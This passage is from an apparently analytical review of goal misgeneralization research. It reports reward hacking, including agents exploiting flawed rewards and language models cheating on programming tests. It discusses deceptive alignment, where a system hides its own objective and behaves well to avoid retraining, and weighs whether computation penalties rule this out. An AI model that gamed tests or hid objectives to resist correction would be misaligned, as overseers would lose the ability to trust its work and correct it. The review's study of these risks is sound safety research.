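The method also has to find or create distinguishing levels, and it failed when the training levels included none and its edits couldn't create any. The reward must also be correct in these unusual situations, which a designer may not have thought about. In the corner and dish games, the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training.

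### When the choice is close to a tie

Chance affects the learned goal more when the network's bias is small relative to the variation between random seeds. As a simple model, suppose the bias gives goal A an average advantage of b over goal B, and this advantage varies between seeds with a standard deviation of s. If the variation is normally distributed and each run learns whichever goal has the advantage, the ratio b/s determines how often runs learn A.

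| b/s | Runs that learn goal A | Lowest expected squared error of a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

CoinRun and the cheese maze seem to be near the bottom of the table, and the choice between colour channels on a black background near the top. At least two solutions fit the training data well in all of these cases. The evidence suggests that the network learns the easier goal when one is much easier to learn, as reaching a fixed location seems to be. When the goals are about equally easy, as with the red and green channels, chance has much more influence.

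A small change in an agent's input can turn a near-tie between two goals into a clear preference for one. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues usually marked the cheese in one layer of the input and the dish in six. When they used one layer for each, ordinary training was fairly resistant to misgeneralization even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding layers for the dish made agents much more likely to pursue it. The extra layers added no information about the dish's position, but they probably made it easier for the network to learn to use that position.

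A cap on network size might help predict which goal is learned in the cheese maze, if networks under the cap could learn to head for a fixed corner but not to recognise cheese. It would not help predict whether a network learns to rely on the red or the green channel, because both should need about the same number of parameters.

### Changing the training budget

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training in the dish game to measure how the goal changes with the amount of training. When 1 in 1,000 levels distinguished the two goals, agents with ordinary training still pursued the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually switched to the cheese with further training. When distinguishing levels were rarer, agents given 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training were still more prone to pursue the dish than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

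In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed the change more closely in a cheese game with no inner walls. In one version, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head towards the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. With each change, the agent's regret fell and its local learning coefficient, the measure of how many parameters matter, rose sharply.

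Elliott and colleagues explain these stages by the trade-off between fit and complexity. Their formula for when an idealized learner switches to a more complicated policy has the same form as Carroll's, but uses the gap in regret instead of the gap in loss. An agent that heads for the corner loses reward only when the cheese is somewhere else. If such episodes become ten times rarer, the regret gap is about ten times smaller, and the switch should take a little more than ten times as long. This prediction agrees in direction with the dish game results, but Elliott and colleagues tested only the order of the stages and the changes in complexity, not the predicted switching times.

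In these games, agents with little training tended to learn a simple proxy, which more training could correct. Someone who knew that the corner was easier to learn than the cheese could have predicted that an agent whose training stopped early would seek the corner, even though the intended goal was the cheese.

None of these experiments varied network size, planning depth or thinking time while measuring which goal an agent learned. The closest evidence on network size comes from classifiers. Among the hair-colour networks, for example, larger ones relied more on the shortcut when training gave the rare groups extra weight.

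## Whether a penalty on computation rules out hidden objectives

An agent that has learned to seek the corner of a maze goes there whether or not anyone is testing it, so researchers can discover its goal by moving the cheese elsewhere. This test might not work on a system that understands its own training. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possibility they call *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has its own objective, knows what training rewards, and behaves accordingly so that training won't change its objective.

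Suppose two cleaning robots both have the goal of filling their dust bags. The first has never encountered a potted plant. The second leaves plants alone during training because it predicts that its makers would retrain it if it vacuumed up the soil. Adding plants to the training rooms would expose the first robot's goal but not the second's. A penalty on computation that ruled out robots like the second would therefore remove the goals that are hardest to infer from behaviour in training.

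A penalty on computation might rule out hidden objectives because pursuing them takes extra reasoning. Any robot that cleans well has to work out how to clean, but one that cleans only to serve a hidden objective also has to work out that it should clean. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines this extra reasoning. The system must conclude that doing well in training serves its objective, and keep checking whether that is still true. Carlsmith compares an innocent suspect, who only has to remember the night of the murder, with a guilty one, who has to invent a story and keep it consistent.

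### Short, fast and small programs

Whether this extra work matters depends on which solutions training favours when several score equally well. Theorists describe this preference as a *prior*, the probability of each solution before the data are taken into account. A *simplicity prior* favours short programs, for example by halving a program's probability for every extra bit of length. A *speed prior* favours programs that finish in few steps. A *circuit-size prior* favours solutions that need few logic gates (AND, OR and NOT operations) when written as a circuit without loops.

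The shortest program may not be the fastest. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, gives the example of predicting how spheres bounce around in a box. The shortest program checks every pair for collisions, which takes 4,950 checks at each moment for 100 spheres. If each sphere met only the same six neighbours in training, a program with a list of neighbours would need only 300 checks, but the list would make it longer. A simplicity prior favours the shorter program, but a strong enough speed prior favours the one with the list, which misses most collisions once the spheres mix. A penalty on running time can therefore cause failures in new conditions, although training on spheres that mix would prevent this one. With an extreme penalty, the best program may be a table of memorized answers, which is useless for new inputs.

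A speed prior on ordinary programs also needs some preference for short ones. Infinitely many programs finish within ten steps, because they can differ in instructions they never reach, and equal probabilities for infinitely many programs cannot add up to one. Circuits avoid this problem because only finitely many have a given number of gates. Hubinger points out that the number of gates is a kind of description length, so a circuit-size prior already combines speed with simplicity.

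### Can the smallest circuit hide an objective?

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a system with aims of its own. He was fairly convinced that short programs with unlimited running time could contain one. Such a program might consist of a simple objective and a powerful planner, and it could run long enough to compute that it should do well in training.

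It seems possible to remove the extra reasoning from a circuit. Suppose part of the circuit computes whether to predict well, and in training the answer is always yes. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit with the same outputs, so the original was not the smallest. This argument requires separating the reasoning about whether to do the task from the reasoning about how to do it. A circuit might use the same gates for both, or mix the two so thoroughly that no efficient method could separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, but nobody could prove it by showing how to build one. Christiano presented the claim as a conjecture and left it open.

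The conjecture would not rule out proxy goals even if it were true. A system might need fewer gates to pursue a proxy directly, as animals pursue food, than to work out what serves the training objective.

Hubinger then argued that even the smallest circuit might have a hidden objective. The argument has four steps:

1. Take a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit that does well on them has to learn as it goes. Each task might supply some labelled pictures and ask for the label of a new one.
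2. For each task, this circuit searches for a suitable policy and then runs it.
3. On at least one task, the policy it finds has a hidden objective.
4. Combine the collection into a single task that begins by picking one of the originals at random. The expected score on the combined task is the average score on the originals,

$$V_{\text{combined}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_T\big[V_T(\pi)\big]$$

so the same circuit is the smallest one that reaches the required score. There is then a single task whose smallest circuit runs a policy with a hidden objective.

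The fourth step is sound, but it would work just as well for any other property of a policy, so the conclusion depends on the second and third steps. Critics of the second step asked why the smallest circuit would search for a policy instead of having a good one built in. Hubinger answered that a circuit with built-in policies needs more gates for each added task, whereas a circuit that learns stays the same size. If each built-in policy took 1,000 gates and a learning circuit took 5 million, the learning circuit would be smaller for any collection of more than 5,000 tasks.

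Hubinger assumed the third step but gave a reason to believe it. A quick search finds whichever policy is easiest to reach, which is probably one with a short description rather than the one that runs fastest. A penalty on computation could therefore produce a circuit whose own search favours short programs, the kind that raised the original worry. The circuit needs enough gates to run the policy it finds, so the outer penalty still limits how much that policy can compute, but within that limit the circuit's search need not favour policies that compute less.

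### Speed and simplicity together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (Shavit, 2022) argues that the right mixture of speed and simplicity priors favours systems without hidden objectives. It compares three designs that share the same planner. The direct design stores a good proxy for the training objective and pursues it. The rederiving design stores only a very simple objective of its own, and each time works out both that it should do well in training and what training rewards. The double design stores both objectives and checks which one to pursue.

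The table gives an invented example. It leaves out the planner and the ordinary work of planning, which are the same for all three designs. A design's total penalty is its extra length in bits plus k times its extra steps, where k is the number of bits added to the penalty for each extra step.

| Design | Extra bits | Extra steps per decision | Total cost, k = 0.5 | Total cost, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
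| Direct | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Rederiving | 30 | 150 | 105 | 330 |
| Double | 240 | 5 | 242.5 | 250 |

The double design always ranks below the direct one because it is longer and slower. The rederiving design ranks above the direct one when the penalty on time is small, and below it once k exceeds about 1.13. Shavit's case therefore depends on the claim that storing a useful fact incurs a smaller penalty than working it out again for every decision. The argument for this claim is that a search must consider several wrong candidates before it finds the right one. Shavit describes this as an intuition and suggests measuring the exchange rate in existing systems.

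Memory could undermine the argument. If the rederiving design could save its conclusion and use it for 1,000 decisions, its 150 extra steps would average 0.15 per decision. At k = 2, its total penalty would then be about 30, far below the direct design's. Carlsmith notes that a saved conclusion also takes up space, so the extra length may offset part of this reduction. That depends on whether training penalizes the storage the system uses.

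It also matters whether the penalty falls on maximum or average running time, a distinction Colognese (2022) draws in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* If a system may use up to 100 steps and an easy task needs only 20, it can use the other 80 for anything else. A penalty on the average applies to those extra steps too. Shavit's proposed training method starts with a few passes through the network and adds more until the system performs well, which sets a maximum. Colognese also considers letting a network answer from an early layer and penalizing later answers, which is closer to penalizing the average.

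A reader of Shavit's essay objected that nobody knows how to train a planner with a separate, replaceable objective, so the three designs may be poor models of what ordinary training produces. Shavit replied that if a system's objective were made of many heuristics, a second objective would take up even more space. This is a reasonable defence against the double design, but it doesn't help estimate how much computation the other two would need.

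Even if the mixture of priors works, the direct design pursues a proxy, so it can still misgeneralize when conditions change. The argument also compares only finished solutions. A system might acquire a wrong goal early in training, later come to understand its situation, and then behave well to protect that goal. Shavit sets this possibility aside. The grokking experiments give some reason to take it seriously, since networks with the same training data reached different solutions depending on what they had learned before.

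### How large the cost might be

Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation a hidden objective needs with the parameters it saves. Suppose a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and working out that it should do well in training takes ten of them. The hidden objective then uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. It can save parameters by being simpler than the objective that training rewards, but the saving should be small. A capable network already represents concepts such as honesty, so pointing to one as a goal should take few extra parameters. Carlsmith allows a million parameters out of a trillion for this, or 0.0001 per cent.

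A hidden objective takes up a share of the available time that is 1,000 times the share of available parameters it saves. On this estimate, training would favor a hidden objective only if saving a given percentage of parameters mattered more than 1,000 times as much as saving the same percentage of computation. Carlsmith thinks this unlikely but calls the calculation hazy. The calculation may not apply to a network that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with its main task, or to one with a memory.

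Both shares may also be too small to affect training. If running time made up a tenth of the training score, a 0.1 per cent increase in running time would lower the score by only 0.01 per cent. Many developers would stop training long before reaching that precision. Chance could also outweigh the difference, as in other near-ties between goals. If the variation between random seeds were normally distributed and typically ten times the faster solution's advantage, that solution would win in only about 54 per cent of runs.

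Carlsmith also considers whether caring directly about a task might bring an advantage besides the time it saves. Someone who loves stacking bricks may develop better habits and a better eye for bricks than someone of equal ability who does it to earn money for something else. Carlsmith calls this speculative and gives it little weight. He found none of these arguments from speed, simplicity or direct interest very forceful. *Scheming AIs* puts the probability at about 25 per cent that a model will do well in training substantially as a way for AI systems to gain power later. The estimate is for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and is trained with the standard methods of 2023.

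A developer could penalize computation time more heavily, but the system might perform worse. Hubinger points to experiments in which error on new data peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, and falls again for larger networks. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore produce error near the peak. Penalizing depth, the number of layers that must run one after another, is less of a problem because networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well.

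### Networks with a fixed size and running time

These arguments also assume that training benefits from removing unnecessary reasoning. A standard network performs the same number of operations on every input, whatever those operations achieve, so removing hidden reasoning would not make it faster. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argued against the idea that hidden objectives are likely because many different objectives would give a system a reason to hide them. In the debate that followed, one of them objected that training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. On this view, priors over programs or circuits of different sizes do not apply to neural networks.

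One possible reply is that hidden reasoning can still take up steps that the network could have used to score better. Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 per cent assumes this. But hidden reasoning lowers the score only if the network needs those steps for its task, and a large network with an easy task has plenty to spare.

Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the analysis to algorithms of a fixed size. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, works out a version of this in which all programs have the same length and their memory and running time are capped. Every program starts with the same probability. Suppose the length is 100 bits and one solution needs only 20 of them. The other 80 can take any values, so there are 2⁸⁰ versions of that solution. A solution that needs 50 bits has only 2⁵⁰ versions, so it is about a billion times less likely. Simple solutions therefore have a large advantage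 even though nothing penalizes length.

Bushnaq derives a similar result for neural networks, replacing the number of programs with the share of parameter settings that produce a solution. The result bounds the total prediction error of an idealized learner that keeps updating on new answers, even if the inputs change. It does not describe ordinary training or a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. How closely the solutions favored in networks match those favored in programs is still an open problem.

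This answers part of the objection, but it gives little reason to expect that favoring speed will rule out hidden objectives. In Bushnaq's set-up, a solution that uses ten steps has no advantage over an equally simple one that uses every step the cap allows. Fixing the size and running time therefore leaves a preference for simpler solutions and a maximum running time, but no preference for faster solutions within that maximum.

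Penalizing the size of the parameters might indirectly penalize computation. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to the output of the previous layer. For a class of functions that are hard to approximate, Jacot proves that keeping a measure of parameter size small also limits the number of gates needed to compute the function. Unused connections in a large network add nothing to this measure, so a fixed network can behave as if its size varied.

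The guarantee is loose, however, because the resulting circuit can have as many gates as the square of the minimum. Where 1,000 gates would be enough, it might have a million, which leaves ample room for a small amount of hidden reasoning. Jacot's measure also differs from the one that ordinary weight decay penalizes, and the proof does not show that training finds its smallest value.

For networks that run the same layers repeatedly, a similar penalty favours short programs instead. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped networks that store each parameter with fixed precision and can use as much memory as they need. If K(f) is the length of the shortest program for a function f, the smallest parameter norm of a network that computes f grows, in suitable units, like

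$$\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

A program of a million bits would need very roughly 50,000 non-zero parameters. Running time does not appear in the formula, so a network that loops a thousand times incurs the same penalty as one with the same parameters that loops ten times. If training found the smallest norm, weight decay would favour the kind of program that worried Christiano, with a short description and a long running time. But Musat's proof covers only the best possible solution, not how training reaches it. Musat also found that choosing each parameter independently at random does not easily reproduce the usual preference for short programs.

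### Charging for written reasoning

The objection from fixed running time is weaker when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes another pass through the network, so the model can use more computation on some questions than on others, and developers can penalize that use. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties in reinforcement learning as one of the main ways to make reasoning more efficient. Some methods cut off reasoning at a strict limit, while others penalize length but are more lenient on long answers, because hard questions may need them.

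*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard form of the reward for an answer of ℓ tokens:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-\gamma\,\ell & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is a speed penalty on the average, as Colognese recommends, and γ helps set the exchange rate that Shavit wanted to measure. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and a correct answer that takes 2,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.8. Spending another 20 tokens to work out why to answer correctly would reduce that reward by 0.002. One more percentage point of accuracy would raise the average reward by 0.008, four times as much. Developers keep γ small so that length does not dominate the reward, and *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often makes models perform worse.

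Such a penalty also leaves much unnecessary text. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that a much smaller share of the steps in longer reasoning make a real difference to the result. It criticizes most existing methods for treating every step as equally valuable. In theory, a penalty that fell mainly on steps that don't help the answer would discourage reasoning about a hidden objective more than a uniform penalty would, at the same average length.

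However, a length penalty applies only to written tokens. A single forward pass uses the same amount of computation whatever it achieves, and the ten steps in Carlsmith's example would fit easily into one pass. A conclusion stored in the parameters would not need any tokens either. A length penalty therefore most strongly discourages hidden objectives that take long reasoning to pursue, and may have no effect on those that take very little.

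These methods aim to save computation, so improvements in length and accuracy do not show what happens to a model's objectives. Researchers could test this by giving models a known hidden objective, continuing their training with several values of γ and many seeds, and measuring how often the objective survives. If it survived equally often at every value, the penalty on the extra reasoning would be too small to matter, at least for that objective. If it disappeared more often as γ rose, researchers would still have to check that the penalty had removed the objective and not just the written reasoning about it.

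## What happens when limits are relaxed

Developers have mostly been relaxing limits. Each generation of systems tends to have more parameters, more training and more computation per answer than the last. This could make a system's goals easier to predict, because a system with more resources has less need to rely on a proxy, but it could also make them harder to predict, because the system may find ways to score well that its designer never considered.

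### Larger agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such surprises in small agents. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward itself. Goal misgeneralization, by contrast, can happen even when the reward is correct. The agents controlled cars, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a simulated patient or played the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and then scored the agents on the true reward, meaning the one a designer would want. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

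For five of the nine flawed rewards, larger networks earned less of the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size. The table describes four of the nine flawed rewards.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | Average speed replaces commuting time | Stopped cars from merging |
| Pandemic restrictions | Political cost is missing | Imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection |
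| Insulin | Health risk counts, but expense does not | Gave more insulin, at a higher total cost |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting replaces the game score | Flew better and scored more points |

In the highway task, cars join a main road from a ramp, and the agent controls a few of them. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the main road and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average across all 21 is 28.6, so stopping earns more of the flawed reward. But if the stopped car takes an hour to get through a 3-kilometre stretch, the average trip takes 267 seconds, compared with 107 seconds if it merges.

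An observer who had seen only the small networks could not have told whether they were pursuing speed or short commutes, because merging looked like a sensible way to achieve either. The size limit hid the difference, much as January did for the heating controller. Relaxing the limit made the agent's next move harder to predict from its past behavior, but made its goal easier to identify.

Someone who worked out the best possible policy for average speed could have predicted the stopped car without training any networks, but predicting the network size at which the car would stop would have been much harder. Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating trends from smaller networks will miss some cases of reward hacking. Checking that the flawed reward usually rises and falls with the true one can also miss hacking, since the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks where agents hacked.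 The researchers also tried to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

Relaxing other limits had similar effects. In a version of Riverraid with too small a penalty for jerky movement, the true reward rose early in training and then fell. In a traffic task, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely earned about the same flawed reward but less of the true one. More testing for infection gave the pandemic agent better information, and its true reward fell slightly.

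Extra capacity did no harm in the pacifist version of Riverraid because the flawed reward and the true one favoured the same skill. A plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which earn points. Some agents still found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Whether more capacity does harm seems to depend on what the best policy for the flawed reward is and whether the network can find it. Capacity can also change which solution a network learns when the reward has no flaw, as with the wider transformers that memorized more.

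### Reward hacking in language models

Studies of language models seem to conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) gave models long programming tasks that they could complete honestly, and showed them only some of the tests. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero.

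These results fit together if models mostly cheat when honest work fails. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this. It tested five models on text games with built-in opportunities to cheat, and most cheated more as the games got harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a model first tries a task honestly and, if it fails, uses any exploit it can find.

| Model | Tasks it can do honestly | Chance of finding an exploit | Hacking on ordinary tasks | Hacking on impossible tasks |
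|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Middling | 40% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

Hacking rises with capability on impossible tasks, but on ordinary tasks it rises and then falls, because the strong model can usually solve them without an exploit. A forecaster who tested the strong model only on ordinary tasks would see it behave well 91 per cent of the time and could easily misjudge what it would do on harder ones.

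Training also affects how often a model cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The reward matters too. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, using two different rewards. Larger models hacked less, but even the largest model, trained on clean data with the better reward, had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

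More thinking can speed up reward hacking without much changing the end result. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a test with a fake reward that models could earn by using the word "absolutely". Models trained to think before answering exploited it sooner than models that answered directly, but both ended up near the maximum reward.

Reward hacking may also become more stable as models get larger. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models with known faults, including reward hacking, to behave more consistently. This reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It never did so in models with 70 billion parameters, where hacking usually got worse. The researchers' explanation, a guess based on about ten runs, is that larger models carry out their hacking strategies more coherently, so the training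 reinforces those strategies.

### Systematic and scattered errors

The car on the ramp fails in the same way every time. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues, separates systematic error like this from scatter between tries, using a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

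Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and the model's own average.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 104, 112, 104, 112 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 98, 102, 98, 102 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

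The last model is much more accurate than the others, yet its error incoherence is as high as it can be. This is possible because error incoherence describes the kind of error a model makes, not the amount.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. On all the tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

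The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed the same or rose slightly with size, although that trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than the number of parameters did. On the science questions, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error incoherence when they reasoned for the same length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

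In a more controlled test, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster with size than variance did. The researchers interpret this to mean that, as models grow, they learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

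### Thinking for longer, by chance and by design

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the main result. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The half with more reasoning had clearly higher error incoherence and about the same accuracy.

Deliberately raising the reasoning budget, which users can set, improved accuracy. It also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect on consistency is the opposite of the one found in ordinary variation, and much weaker.

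Both results make sense if a long answer is often a sign of trouble. A model that makes a mistake may backtrack and try something else, so its unusually long attempts produce widely varying answers. A larger budget, by contrast, gives every attempt more room to correct mistakes. Similarly, patients who spend longer in hospital are sicker on average, but sending them home early would not make them well. The budget experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of limiting thinking time, and it suggests that relaxing the limit makes errors a little easier to predict. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presents tasks built so that longer reasoning lowers performance.

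Running a model several times and averaging the answers had a larger and more reliable effect. If E answers are independent, averaging them divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. In the second row of the table above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 16 to 4 and the error incoherence from 20 to 6 per cent. The researchers confirmed the pattern with o4-mini on science questions, averaging up to 32 answers. But averaging works only where a model can start again, which an agent usually can't do after deleting a file or sending a payment.

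### Does the measure say anything about goals?

The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Critics objected to drawing conclusions about a model's goals from how scattered its errors are. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error comes from variance, but the total is so small that the model could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent under the paper's measure.

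Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but argued that the accurate model is still reassuring. If its errors are mostly scatter, any unintended goal it pursues will probably change from one run to the next. A system that secretly pursued its own goal would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But RobertM argued, in an exchange with another commenter, that such a system could look friendly and incoherent while researchers were measuring it. This seems right, because the cleaning robot that leaves plants alone until training is over would show no bias about plants in the training rooms.

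Bias also combines errors from wrong goals with errors from lack of ability. RobertM points out that the small transformers in the optimizer test missed the lowest point because they could not follow the procedure, and nothing suggests that they were aiming for a different point. It is therefore hard to conclude from this test that large models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it.

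A commenter who defended the study connected it more directly to goal misgeneralization. A capable agent with a wrong goal can usually identify which action serves that goal, so it should make the same mistake repeatedly, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Scattered errors would then be evidence against a wrong goal. But on exam questions and software repairs, the intended goal and a proxy rarely call for different actions. The CoinRun agent would also have shown little bias if researchers had tested it only on levels with the coin at the end.

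*The Hot Mess of AI* partly recognises this by dividing bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{model}}+\text{bias}_{\text{reward}}$$

Bias is the sum of two gaps, the first between what the model does and what training rewards, and the second between what training rewards and what the designer wants. Suppose the gaps are 5 and 3, and the variance is 64. The squared bias is also 64, so the error incoherence is 50 per cent. If a more capable model removes the first gap and cuts the variance to 1, the error falls from 128 to 10, but 90 per cent of what remains comes from the flawed reward. The researchers believe that their own tasks had no serious flaws of this kind. They expect such flaws, where they exist, to dominate as models improve, as happened with Pan's cars.

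Other critics questioned why scatter is linked with length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the question and reveal little about the model. Splitting answers by length within each question does not rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that the measure combines losing track of an instruction given much earlier, failing to look for information, and having the wrong values. It predicts that the first of these explains most of the scatter in long tasks, and proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error goes away. If it did, the relevant limit would be on using earlier information, and more thinking time alone might not help.

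RobertM criticised how the study presented its results on model size, arguing that coherence had stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, saying the count depends on how one weighs the experiments, but apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post. The post, revised after this criticism, now describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

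### Newer models

*The Hot Mess of AI* tested models that were among the most advanced in the summer of 2025, when the research was done. Later studies have mostly measured how consistently agents succeed or behave, without separating bias from variance. Rabanser and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. Success remained inconsistent across runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their attempts differ more.

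The way consistency is measured could also explain part of this. A weak model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time scores 0.64 for consistency because it nearly always fails, while a better model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.04. As a model improves from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding, its consistency has to fall before it rises.

Forecasters also need to know what varies between runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but in different orders. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), covering 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks, found that agents reliably used the same tools in the same order and varied only in the details they entered. Those details had no significant effect on success. The two studies used different tasks, and the second found that a clear task description did more for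 consistency than the choice of model.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips. Results varied less for agents based on GPT-5.2 than for those based on the smaller GPT-5-mini, but each group had only four to six runs, most of which used slightly different versions of the agent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that reliability is still uneven even on elementary questions that take a single reply.

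### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

Another line of research suggests that larger models have more orderly goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). In their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

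$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the utilities differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models expressed firmer preferences, and the formula predicted their choices better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices between pairs would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

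The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models grew, probably because their training data overlap. If large models converge on similar preferences, an observer can learn something about the next model's preferences by measuring the current one's. Observers have to measure them because some preferences seem hard to predict from training. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

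In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dispute the idea that each model has a single preference ranking with some noise. They had seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all their tests, they found that noise around a single ranking could not explain such patterns.

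One proposal is that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. An observer who knew which ranking was in use could easily predict each answer, but the ranking could change from one answer to the next. In the dilemmas about the car, the number of rankings needed ranged from about one for Gemma 4 31B to about five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Model size does not fully explain this difference, since Gemma 4 31B needed about three rankings for jokes.

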